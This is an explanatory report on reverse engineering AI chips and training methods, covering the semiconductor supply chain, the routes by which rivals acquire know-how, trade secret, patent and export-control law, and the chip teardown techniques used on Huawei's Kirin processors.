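# Reverse engineering of AI hardware and training methods, and the secrecy meant to prevent it

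## What is there to copy in an advanced AI system?

The models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from a long supply chain. One Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. A few factories can use those machines well, other firms design the chips, and a small number of laboratories connect thousands of chips to train a model. All of these organisations have know-how that their rivals want, and they keep much of it secret.

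Reverse engineering means studying a thing itself to work out how it works or how someone made it. For example, an engineer can cut open a chip and photograph its wiring, or a researcher can infer a model's design from the timing of its answers. How much this reveals depends on whether the know-how is in an object, a file, a person's skill, or behaviour that any customer can observe.

### From the machines to the answers

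A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of tiny switches and the wiring between them. Factories make many chips at a time on silicon discs called wafers, building up the pattern layer by layer. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines, according to Tom's Hardware in *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Even ASML doesn't have all the knowledge needed to build them. The *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report counts 5,100 suppliers, and one of them, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, is its only source of lenses and mirrors. ASML also says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and hard to find in other industries, so it trains its own. The knowledge is therefore spread across the machines, documents at several companies, and people who took years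 to learn the work.

A factory that buys the machine still needs a process recipe, which specifies the ordered steps, materials and machine settings that turn a blank wafer into chips. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading holder of such recipes. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and in 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Its engineers keep working on a recipe long after the first good chip. Much of the 2025 effort on its newest process, which it calls 2-nanometre, went into raising the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Some of this know-how is written down. Since 2013, TSMC employees have recorded trade secrets in a company register, which now holds 670,000 entries (TSMC, 2026). This is the company's own count and doesn't measure the entries' value (3,858 have won its internal award), but it suggests that a process recipe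 is made up of many small findings rather than a single formula that could be stolen.

Chip designs belong mostly to companies that own no factory, of which Nvidia is the best known. Designers start with code that describes what the circuit should do. They finish with a layout file that they send to the foundry, according to York University's student manual *Digital VLSI Layout Tutorial*. The online explainer *How a chip is designed* says that the foundry gives designers a process design kit, a package of data about its process, and that its staff check the plans and tell designers what the factory can and cannot make. After handing over the file, the designer normally has little or no view of the manufacturing, according to *Fabrication, packaging, and final product*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. So the designer knows what the chip does, the foundry knows how to make it, and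 neither could easily do the other's work.

An AI processor is idle whenever it waits for data, so it needs fast memory close by. Memory makers, such as the Korean firm SK hynix, have their own process recipes. NVIDIA has announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix on next-generation memory. TSMC's CoWoS packaging service mounts processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory together in one package. Anyone who opens the package can see how the parts are arranged, but not how the factory produces it reliably.

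A training cluster is a large number of these units, connected so that they can work on one model at the same time. NVIDIA sells much of this ready-made. Its liquid-cooled Blackwell system joins 36 general-purpose processors and 72 AI processors, and the company has built layers of software on CUDA, its platform for programming the chips. The units are connected by networks such as NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue* puts sales of these networking products at 142% above the year before. Customers who buy the hardware and software still need experience in keeping thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks. That experience is held by their own engineers and built into the scripts those engineers write.

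Training data are files held by AI developers and their data suppliers. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, lists the kinds in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026): trillions of words scraped from the internet and elsewhere, examples that people wrote for the purpose, ratings that compare one answer with another, and text generated by other models. Much of the raw web text is open to everyone, but the developers' choice of what to keep and the material they paid for are not.

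The training recipe is the data mixture, algorithms, settings and order of stages that a developer uses to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the think tank RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that one recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and that each form can be stolen in a different way. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a valuable trick may take only a sentence or two to describe.

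Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that it learns. Having the weights is enough to run the model. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Most top developers keep that file on their own computers, but some release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

Users of a closed model see only its outputs, either in an app or through an API, the interface that lets their programs send requests to a model running on its owner's machines. This last layer isn't secret, since the developer sells it by the word, but outsiders can still learn a good deal from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its answers and response times, and that rivals easily noticed and copied the general idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering. A subtle improvement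 in training, however, may leave no visible trace in the outputs.

### What people know and cannot write down

Some of this knowledge can't be copied from a file. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied this problem in nuclear weapons. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire this skill by doing, and a newcomer usually has to learn it beside someone who has it or rebuild it by trial and error.

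Their best illustration is Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Writing in The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, go further and argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would become, in a qualified sense, uninvented. Their argument relies on case evidence, though good case evidence, from the history of the weapons' spread and designers' recollections.

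It is less clear how much of AI depends on tacit skill in this way. ASML's trouble finding engineers fits the pattern, but training methods often don't. The experts the RAND team consulted thought some of the field's most important ideas, including the attention mechanism used in nearly all current language models, were compact enough to leak in a chat at a party. This suggests that tacit skill protects hardware better than it protects models, though running a very large training job surely takes some of it too.

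### Five ways to get the same knowledge

Suppose a laboratory has found a better way to train models to reason. A rival might study the product, which is reverse engineering in the strict sense. The rival can examine the model's weights directly if the laboratory has released them, but otherwise it has no object to take apart.

The rival might also find the method independently, without access to the laboratory. Security measures can't prevent this, so how often it happens matters a great deal for secrecy. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, an American government test in which the laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about how nuclear weapons work to design one from unclassified sources. The physicists had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. A rival that sees a reasoning model on sale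 likewise knows that one can be built.

Hiring is quicker. Toner says that researchers who change jobs often carry training secrets between companies and between countries. Hiring is also the only one of the five routes that reliably transfers tacit knowledge, because the person who has the skill comes too.

Theft includes both insiders taking files and intruders breaking in. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding was convicted in January 2026 after copying large volumes of confidential material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.

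The last route is distillation, in which a rival sends many questions through the API, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This copies some of the model's abilities but may never reveal how the laboratory trained it. Toner is firm that nobody can steal a whole model this way, but that it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training.

The law treats these routes very differently, even when the rival ends up knowing the same thing. They also take different amounts of time, which matters because the main thing at stake is usually lead time, or how long the first holder of a capability has it before a rival matches it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a secret stops giving an advantage when somebody else finds it or a better technique makes it obsolete. They think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others might do so for years.

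### A chip, a design file and a set of weights

Imagine three rivals, each of whom has obtained one thing and nothing else.

An organization that obtains one finished AI chip can put it in a server the next day and run programs on it, since the supporting software is widely available. It can also start cutting the chip open. But it cannot make a second chip, because it lacks the design files, the process recipe, the memory supply and the factory. One chip also provides very little computing power compared with a cluster of thousands.

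The rival with the chip's design files knows far more. It can study how the designers arranged the circuit, simulate parts of it and borrow ideas for its own products, but it can't make the chip without a factory. The designers drew the layout to fit one foundry's process, and that foundry may refuse the order. Another foundry would need a reworked design and might not be able to print such fine features. This is why Toner considers stolen chip designs to be of limited use without access to leading-edge production.

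The rival with the weights is in a much stronger position. If it also has the code that runs the model and enough chips to hold the weights, which are too large for any single chip's memory, it can have the model answering questions the next day. It gets the model without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. It can also retrain the model for its own purposes and remove the safeguards. That helps explain why companies guard weights more closely than anything else. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft.

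Someone who has a model's weights still lacks the ability to make the next model. Weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them, but not the data or the full recipe, and the copy falls behind as the original owner develops better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which someone has a technique but no weights. Suppose someone had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, before its inventors published it. That person would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

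### Three questions about any secret

The know-how in this chain varies in how easily an outsider can learn it from the product. An outsider can easily see how memory is arranged around a processor, but usually cannot determine the furnace temperature in step four hundred of a process recipe, because the finished chip shows the result and seldom the setting that produced it.

If a secret can be written down, a thief can take it in a file or a departing employee can remember it, and shorter secrets are harder to guard. Otherwise, a rival has to hire the people who know it or repeat their years of practice.

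A chip design is plainly not enough without the factories and staff to produce the chip. For training recipes, there is some evidence of how much computing power matters. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 language models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with the computing power that went into each. Among the best-performing models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. On these figures, a rival with the recipe but no cluster would stay well behind the leaders. Below the frontier, the developer mattered much more, and some companies needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others for the same result.

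Neither number is conclusive. The models date from October 2022 to March 2025, and the study counts good datasets and help from stronger "teacher" models, as well as secret methods, as a developer's own technology. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold. Some of that gap may exist because the models were built for different purposes, but it is hard to reconcile with a recipe that works every time for anyone who has it.

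## Which laws protect know-how, and when is reverse engineering allowed?

If a company carefully guards a process recipe or a training trick, trade secret law gives it a claim against people who got the information dishonestly or broke a promise to keep it confidential. The company doesn't own the information the way it owns a machine, so anyone who finds the same thing honestly may use it. How much protection the company has therefore depends heavily on what judges and legislators count as honest.

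### What counts as a trade secret

Most American states follow a model text, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (1985). In an undated note, the Conference says 47 states have adopted some version of it. Under the model text, information is a trade secret if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

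According to the drafters' comments, failed experiments can qualify as trade secrets, because proof that a process won't work may be worth a great deal to a competitor about to try it. A laboratory that has tested hundreds of training ideas presumably has many such failures. Two companies can each hold the same secret if each found it independently. But a method that everyone in an industry knows is not a secret, even if the public doesn't know it. The drafters give the example of a way of casting metal that every foundry uses.

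A company can protect its trade secrets in court without having had impenetrable security. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, in which the company had a fence and a checkpoint, made visitors sign confidentiality agreements and banned photographs. The judges thought a jury could reasonably find these measures sufficient, and added that a company needn't hide machines from its own staff and suppliers who have to use them.

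The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who misappropriates it. A person does this by acquiring a secret that they know, or have reason to know, somebody obtained by improper means. Using or disclosing a secret in breach of a duty, or after getting it from someone who breached one, is also misappropriation. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. So if an engineer brings a former employer's files to a new job, the new employer is also liable if it uses them and has reason to know where they came from.

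Congress created a federal right to sue with the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its wording, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), closely follows the state model. The model leaves reverse engineering to the comments, but Congress wrote into the statute itself that improper means do not include reverse engineering or independent derivation. Owners who win may get up to double damages and their lawyers' fees, and in some circumstances a judge will order a seizure before trial.

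The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets similar conditions. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be the subject of reasonable steps to protect it. Information can count as secret because of "the precise configuration and assembly of its components", even if people in the field know each component. This matters for training recipes, since many of the techniques are in published papers and the combination may be the valuable part. The directive also bars companies from making, selling or importing a product that benefits significantly from a stolen secret if they knew, or should have known, about the theft.

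A court's remedies for a stolen secret are limited in time. Suppose company B steals a secret from company A, and a judge orders B to stop using it. Company C then works out the same secret by lawfully taking A's product apart. Under the model act, the order against B should end once B has lost whatever head start the theft gave it. The drafters thought that holding B back any longer would only reduce competition. They also cite a ruling that an injunction should last no longer than the defendant would have needed to discover the secret lawfully.

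The remedy is therefore tied to lead time. This could be a serious weakness in AI, where the RAND team thought some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. By the time a court decides, honest competitors may have caught up, leaving the court nothing to prohibit, although the owner can still claim money.

### When taking a secret is a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes two kinds of deliberate trade-secret theft federal crimes. For ordinary theft of trade secrets, the person must intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be harmed. An individual faces up to ten years in prison. For economic espionage, the person must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an entity or agent acting for one. The maximum rises to 15 years and a $5 million fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section.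 Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, with both offences.

Companies can face much larger fines. The maximum is $5 million for theft and $10 million for espionage, or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is higher. That value includes the research costs the company avoided, so if a stolen method had saved a rival $100 million in research, the fine could reach $300 million or more. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act applies abroad only if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime takes place in the United States. It would not cover a foreign company whose staff acted entirely in their own country.

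Reverse engineering is a defence here too, but the defendant must actually have done it. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* tells prosecutors that a thief can't avoid liability by arguing that the secret "could have been discovered by reverse engineering."

### Why the law lets people take products apart

In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court treated permission to reverse engineer as part of what makes trade secret protection acceptable.

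Harshaw, a division of Kewanee, grew synthetic crystals for detecting radiation. It began research in 1949 with crystals less than two inches across, and by 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it had grown one of 17 inches. Some employees who had signed confidentiality agreements then left. Their new company, Bicron, was formed in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970, eight months later. A trial judge ordered the former employees not to use or disclose 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed.

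Bicron argued that state trade secret law conflicted with federal patent law. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time, and in return the inventor must publish a description full enough for a skilled person to repeat the work. If states protected secrets just as well, inventors might never publish. The Court answered that trade secret law gives much weaker protection. A patent holder can stop everyone, including someone who arrives at the same invention independently, whereas a trade secret holder can't stop independent inventors or people who take the product apart. Chief Justice Burger compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, and thought it unlikely that an inventor with a patentable idea would rely on secrecy instead.

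Burger also expected that without trade secret law, companies would spend more on guards, pay a few trusted people enough to keep them loyal, and share less with suppliers and licensees. This argument is strong in chipmaking, where Nvidia and TSMC could hardly work together without showing each other confidential material.

Not all the justices accepted his guess about inventors' choices. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought that some people might choose secrecy over patents because a secret can last indefinitely, and that Harshaw might have done so. Justice Douglas dissented because the order gave Harshaw potentially perpetual protection against its former employees without requiring it to publish anything. Marshall seems to have been closer to the truth about how companies behave, at least in chipmaking. TSMC's huge register of trade secrets suggests that it relies heavily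 on secrecy, though many of the entries may be too minor to patent.

In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989, also in the WIPO database), the Court struck down a state law that restricted reverse engineering. Bonito had sold a fibreglass boat since 1976, and the record did not show that it had applied for a patent. Florida later banned manufacturers from using someone else's finished hull to form a mould, which was a cheap way to copy it. Bonito sued a competitor under that law and lost because of the Court's ruling.

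Florida's supporters pointed out that the state had banned only one method, and that people could still copy the boat in other ways. Justice O'Connor didn't think this made the ban valid. Florida had forbidden everyone to use the most efficient form of reverse engineering on a product that had been on open sale for more than six years. The ban had no time limit and didn't require the hull's design to be new. If Florida could do this, she saw no principle that would stop a state from banning chemical analysis of an unpatented compound. She also thought the threat of copying was useful, because it pushes inventors to make improvements good enough to patent. In her account, trade secret law mainly protects a product before it goes on sale.

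### Patents, chip layouts and the dissected chip

An AI hardware company's choice between a patent and secrecy depends largely on what a buyer can learn from the finished chip. If the chip reveals the invention, secrecy will fail soon after launch, so a patent is the better protection. A patent on a factory setting, however, would disclose it to every competitor, and the owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside its own factory. The 17-year patent term in both court opinions is out of date, and a US patent now normally lasts 20 years from the filing date.

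Chip layouts also have their own legal protection. By the early 1980s, a rival could copy a chip for a small fraction of its design cost by photographing and tracing its layers, then sell the copy. Patents seldom covered a whole layout, and copyright was poorly suited to functional objects, so Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. The act protects the "mask work", the set of patterns that form the chip's layers. The owner gets ten years of exclusive rights to reproduce the layout and to import or sell chips that contain it. To keep those rights, the owner must register the layout with the Copyright Office within two years of first selling the chip.

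Under the Act's reverse engineering exception, anyone may reproduce a protected layout to teach, analyse or evaluate its ideas, circuitry or organisation. They may use what they learn in their own chip if its layout is original. An engineer may therefore photograph every layer of a competitor's processor to study it, but may not use the photographs to manufacture a copy.

It can be hard to tell whether a company learned from a rival's chip or copied it, and records of its design work help its defense but don't settle the question. In *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992), AMD produced records of long and expensive design work, of the kind Congress had expected an honest reverse engineer to have. But its designers had tried other memory cells without success, looked at Brooktree's chip again and arrived at the same ten-transistor cell. The jury found that AMD had copied, and the appeals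 court upheld the verdict.

| | Trade secret | Patent | Chip layout right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the owner publish? | No | Yes, in full | Registration, with some details withheld |
| May a buyer study the product? | Yes | Yes, but not make or sell the invention | Yes |
| May a rival use its own independent invention? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How long does it last? | Until others know it | 20 years from filing | 10 years |

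A rival may therefore buy an AI chip on the open market, dissect it, and keep what it learns. If the work was long and expensive, the result can even become the rival's own trade secret. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws adds the condition that the buyer must get the product by fair and honest means. A stolen chip, or one smuggled past an export ban, would arguably fail that condition. The rival must also avoid infringing the chip's patents or copying its exact layout. Few layout cases have reached the courts, perhaps because a traced copy is of little use at a different foundry.

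### Photographs from the air and methods in the memory

Someone can learn a company's secret without breaking in or breaking a promise. In the late 1960s two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a DuPont plant under construction in Beaumont, Texas, and took 16 pictures for a client unknown to DuPont. The plant was designed to make methanol by a secret method, and its equipment was visible from the air because the roof wasn't on yet. Quimbee's *E.I. DuPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* records DuPont's argument that a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs.

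In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al* (1970), the Fifth Circuit ruled against the Christophers for photographing a DuPont building site from the air, although they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed. The judges thought it unreasonable to make DuPont pay for a temporary roof over the site just to block aerial photography. The journal note *Torts--Trade Secrets-Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret* reads the ruling as applying where the owner had no reasonable defence available, which makes it narrower than a ban on observation. The model act's drafters list observing an item on public display among the proper means of acquiring a trade secret. The Christophers lost because they had got round precautions DuPont could reasonably rely on.

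Judges have since applied similar reasoning to computers. The National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an Eleventh Circuit case in which a competitor used automated programs to collect millions of quotes from an insurance website. The court considered this improper even though anyone could request a quote. The article also warns that if AI tools make it easy to deduce a secret from public clues, a court may decide that the information was "readily ascertainable" and never qualified for protection. In an old precedent, the owner of an alleged secret in a camera got no relief because buyers could work it out in several days.

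A departing engineer who takes no files but remembers how the old employer did something is harder to deal with. The federal definition of a trade secret covers information however its owner stores it, and American courts have generally refused to excuse former employees for relying on memory. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington's supreme court held that a memorised client list deserved the same protection as a written one. The engineer cannot legally use a specific secret furnace setting or data mixture at the next job, even from memory.

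Trade secret law generally doesn't cover an employee's general skill. The European Union bars its members from using its trade secrets directive to limit "experience and skills honestly acquired" in the normal course of a job, and American courts draw a similar line. An engineer who has learned to sense when a large training run is about to fail may use that ability at any company. But an engineer who remembers a short, valuable trick may not know whether it is a secret or simply good practice. Because tacit skill mostly belongs to the employee, trade secret law gives companies the least protection for the knowledge that rivals would find hardest to obtain in other ways.

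An employer cannot use the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop an employee from taking a new job. A federal judge may put conditions on the job under the Act, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

### A licence that forbids study

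*Bonito Boats* limits what a state may forbid, but a seller can still ask each buyer to promise not to study the product. American courts have mostly enforced such promises.

Harold Bowers sold software for engineers under a shrink-wrap licence, a printed contract that the buyer accepts by opening or using the product. The licence prohibited any reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, had copies by January 1991 and three months later released a revised product with many of the same features. A jury awarded Bowers $3,831,025 for breach of contract. The Federal Circuit upheld that verdict in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies, Inc.* (2003) but threw out his smaller patent award.

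Baystate had argued that federal copyright law, which permits some reverse engineering of software, should override the licence. The majority disagreed, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Copyright Does Not Preempt Contract Claim* reports. Judge Dyk dissented in part, because he thought a state should not let a seller cancel a federal right with a printed notice nobody had negotiated. Most scholars took his side. But Gomulkiewicz, who thinks the majority was right, writes in *Fostering the Business of Innovation* that later courts have followed it.

 

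A contract ban works only against people who accepted the contract. Every user of software or an online service clicks through the terms, but someone who buys a used chip from a stranger has usually agreed to nothing, so a ban suits software and online services better than hardware. Breaking the contract also doesn't automatically turn study into misappropriation. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for Rutgers in early 2025, treats that as an open question. Some courts have held that knowingly violating a website's terms is in itself an improper means. If more courts agree, owners could pursue anyone who knowingly received the information as well as the customer who broke the terms, which would matter a good deal for distillation.

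European law is more explicit about when a contract can ban reverse engineering and when it cannot. The directive permits disassembly only by someone who has no valid duty to limit what they acquire, so a contractual ban can remove the permission. It also lets legislators limit such bans, as they already have for software. Under the EU's separate software directive, a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing how a program behaves. It also cannot stop the user from decompiling the code (turning it back into readable form) where that is necessary to make another program work with it.

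### Know-how as a national asset

All of these laws let the owner decide who can have the know-how. Trade secret law doesn't stop a company from selling its secrets to a foreign buyer. Governments that regard certain know-how as a matter of national security have therefore added laws that restrict the owner too.

In the United States, the main export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They cover goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which can be a drawing, a manual or a spoken explanation. Sending controlled technology abroad may require a licence, even if it is not a trade secret and its owner agrees to the transfer.

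Export controls also apply inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national there, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A chip company in Texas may need a licence before letting an engineer from China on its staff read certain process documents. Permanent residents of the United States and recognised refugees are exempt. When the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements, though older controls on chip technology still applied.

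These export controls don't cover published information or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. An AI laboratory that describes a training method in a public paper hasn't exported it in the legal sense, even if foreign rivals read it. The controls can slow private transfers of knowledge, but they don't restrict a foreign team that works something out from open sources.

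The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad if the goods, or the essential equipment in the plant that made them, are the direct product of specified American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. The rule is powerful because factories can't easily replace the equipment it covers. But it stops applying to manufacturers that learn to do without American tools, which gives them a reason to try.

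For a short time, the United States also had an export control written specifically for model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published its AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted open-weight models because anyone could already download them. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. This ended the control in practice, although removing it from the regulations requires a separate published notice. The rule would have governed developers' decisions to send weights abroad, and a thief who exported stolen weights would have committed one more offence in addition to the several that already apply.

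Taiwan protects know-how through trade secret law. In 2022 its legislature amended the National Security Act to create a crime of economic espionage involving "national core key technologies". Someone who takes or leaks a trade secret in one of these technologies for China or another foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. The government's first list, published in December 2023, had 22 technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and finer. Prosecutors have since applied the law in a case about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. People who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding also need permission to travel to mainland China. The crime still requires a trade secret and a wrongful way of getting it, so a foreign company does not commit it by buying Taiwanese chips and studying them.

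South Korea restricts the owners of know-how more directly. Under its industrial technology protection law of 2006, the government designates "national core technologies", which include advanced memory-chip processes. A company that developed one with state research money needs the government's approval before it sells or licenses the technology abroad. A company that used its own money must report the deal, and the government can stop it on security grounds. Similar checks apply when a foreign investor wants to take over the owner. Anyone who illegally takes a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison, and since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won, up from 1.5 billion.

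These penalties work best on people who still live in the country or plan to return. An engineer who has settled abroad is much harder to arrest, and domestic courts have little power over the foreign employer that now has the knowledge.

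## What can be learned by taking an AI chip apart?

An engineer who lawfully buys an AI chip and cuts it open can learn its layout, how small its features are, what materials it contains and often which company made it. Recovering the complete circuit is possible in principle, but on a modern processor it takes so much time and money that laboratories often study only the parts they care about.

### From the package to the circuit diagram

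*The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, a 2009 paper by Torrance and James, describes the methods used by their employer, the Canadian company Chipworks. The simplest is a product teardown, in which technicians dismantle a device, photograph its boards and list the components. Process analysis examines the inside of a chip to determine what it consists of and how the factory built it. Circuit extraction, the most laborious, aims to produce a netlist, which lists every component in the circuit and every connection between them.

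Work on the chip itself begins with opening the package. Acid dissolves plastic packages without harming the die, the piece of silicon inside. AI processors can be harder to open because several dies may sit under one metal lid. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 research papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that technicians can mill such a lid away.

Next, the technicians often sacrifice one chip by cutting straight down through it. The cut face shows all the layers from the side, so they can measure each layer's thickness and identify its material. They need this information before they strip the layers off other samples, because different materials come off in different ways. In one phone chip, Torrance and James found wiring layers of copper, aluminium and two other metal compounds, with some insulating layers only 47 nanometres thick. (A nanometre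 is a millionth of a millimetre.) They thought a modern laboratory would need more than a hundred stripping recipes, which combine plasma, liquid chemicals and polishing. The surface has to stay flat throughout, and a technician who stops too late damages the layer below. A full extraction uses up many chips because the laboratory needs a separate sample for each layer.

An electron microscope then photographs the exposed layers. Optical microscopes were adequate for chips with 250-nanometre features, but they could not resolve the smallest features from the 180-nanometre generation onwards. Each picture covers only a small patch, so the electron microscope steps across the die automatically, often overnight. Software stitches thousands of pictures into one image of each layer and aligns the layers so that every vertical connection meets the right wires above and below.

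Engineers or software can now mark each transistor and follow each wire. A program then produces the netlist from these marks and checks it for things no working circuit should contain, such as a wire that leads nowhere or two power supplies joined together. These are usually mistakes caused by a speck of dust or a poor picture.

Even a perfect netlist is hard to understand. Researchers call it a "sea of gates", where a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation. The netlist has no labels showing which gates do arithmetic and which control the memory, so experienced analysts have to sort them into blocks, with help from data sheets, patents and even marketing material.

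### Billions of transistors and one microscope

In the 1990s, a typical chip might have had a single layer of metal wiring. Engineers could study it by taping photographs of the chip together, laying them on the floor and marking them with pens, but they can't do this with a current processor.

Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor has two main dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. Photographing one layer of one die at five nanometres per pixel, with a millionth of a second spent on each pixel, would produce about 27 trillion pixels and take one microscope about ten months of continuous work. If the features were half as wide, the pixels would have to be half as wide too, and the job would take four times as long. Laboratories can shorten the job by using more microscopes or by photographing only a few blocks. The upper wiring layers also take less time because their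 wires are much thicker.

The number of transistors matters most in the later stages. A 140-square-millimetre phone processor made with China's best current process has room for roughly 16 billion transistors. Labelling them at one per second would take about 500 years.

The equipment for preparing and imaging samples costs millions of dollars, so most practical users are governments, defence contractors and specialised companies. University research is far behind current chip manufacturing. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers dealt with chips of the 180- to 28-nanometre generations, which came out between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers covered the fin-shaped transistors that followed, and none covered the newest type. Someone may still be able to extract the circuit of a leading AI chip, since a company or intelligence agency that had done so would have little reason to publish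 it.

Automated image analysis helps most with the labelling. Older programs grouped pixels by brightness or compared each patch with a library of known patterns. Newer ones use neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to pick out wires and transistors. A network trained on one chip often does badly on another because chips differ a lot in appearance, as do photographs of the same chip from different laboratories. Labelled pictures are also scarce, partly because the owners' legal rights discourage researchers from sharing them. Some teams therefore train on artificial pictures generated from layout files.

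A small error can matter a great deal, because a program that gets nearly every pixel right but joins two wires that should be separate gives the netlist a short circuit that the real chip doesn't have. Karadağ and colleagues think that people will still have to correct the results by hand and that full automation will remain unrealistic. They may be too pessimistic, since the papers they cite for this date from 2018 and 2020, and image recognition has improved greatly since. But they also examined all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had published with their papers and could reproduce the main results from only seven, which is a reason for some caution about the field's accuracy figures.

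### Huawei's phone chips

The best-known recent teardowns concern Huawei, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and cut off from TSMC's factories in 2020. Yet in September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor called the Kirin 9000S.

TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, took the phone apart and published its first findings after about a day's work. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2% more than the earlier Kirin 9000, and features on it pointed to SMIC, China's leading foundry, as the manufacturer. A name like "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any particular part, so the analysts identified SMIC's process by measuring pitches, the distances at which features such as wires and transistor gates repeat. The pitches were too small for SMIC's 14-nanometre process and too large for anyone's 5-nanometre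 process, so the team concluded that the chip belonged to the 7-nanometre generation. SMIC had reached that generation without EUV lithography, and few people outside China could check this until the phone went on sale.

TechInsights later analyzed the same chip in more depth. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* covers how SMIC manufactured the chip, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives electrical measurements of transistors in one of the chip's processor cores.

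The next big step came with the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (11 December 2025) showed that the chip was made with N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology that was still well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung. Observers had previously guessed at a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre one or an improved version of the old one.

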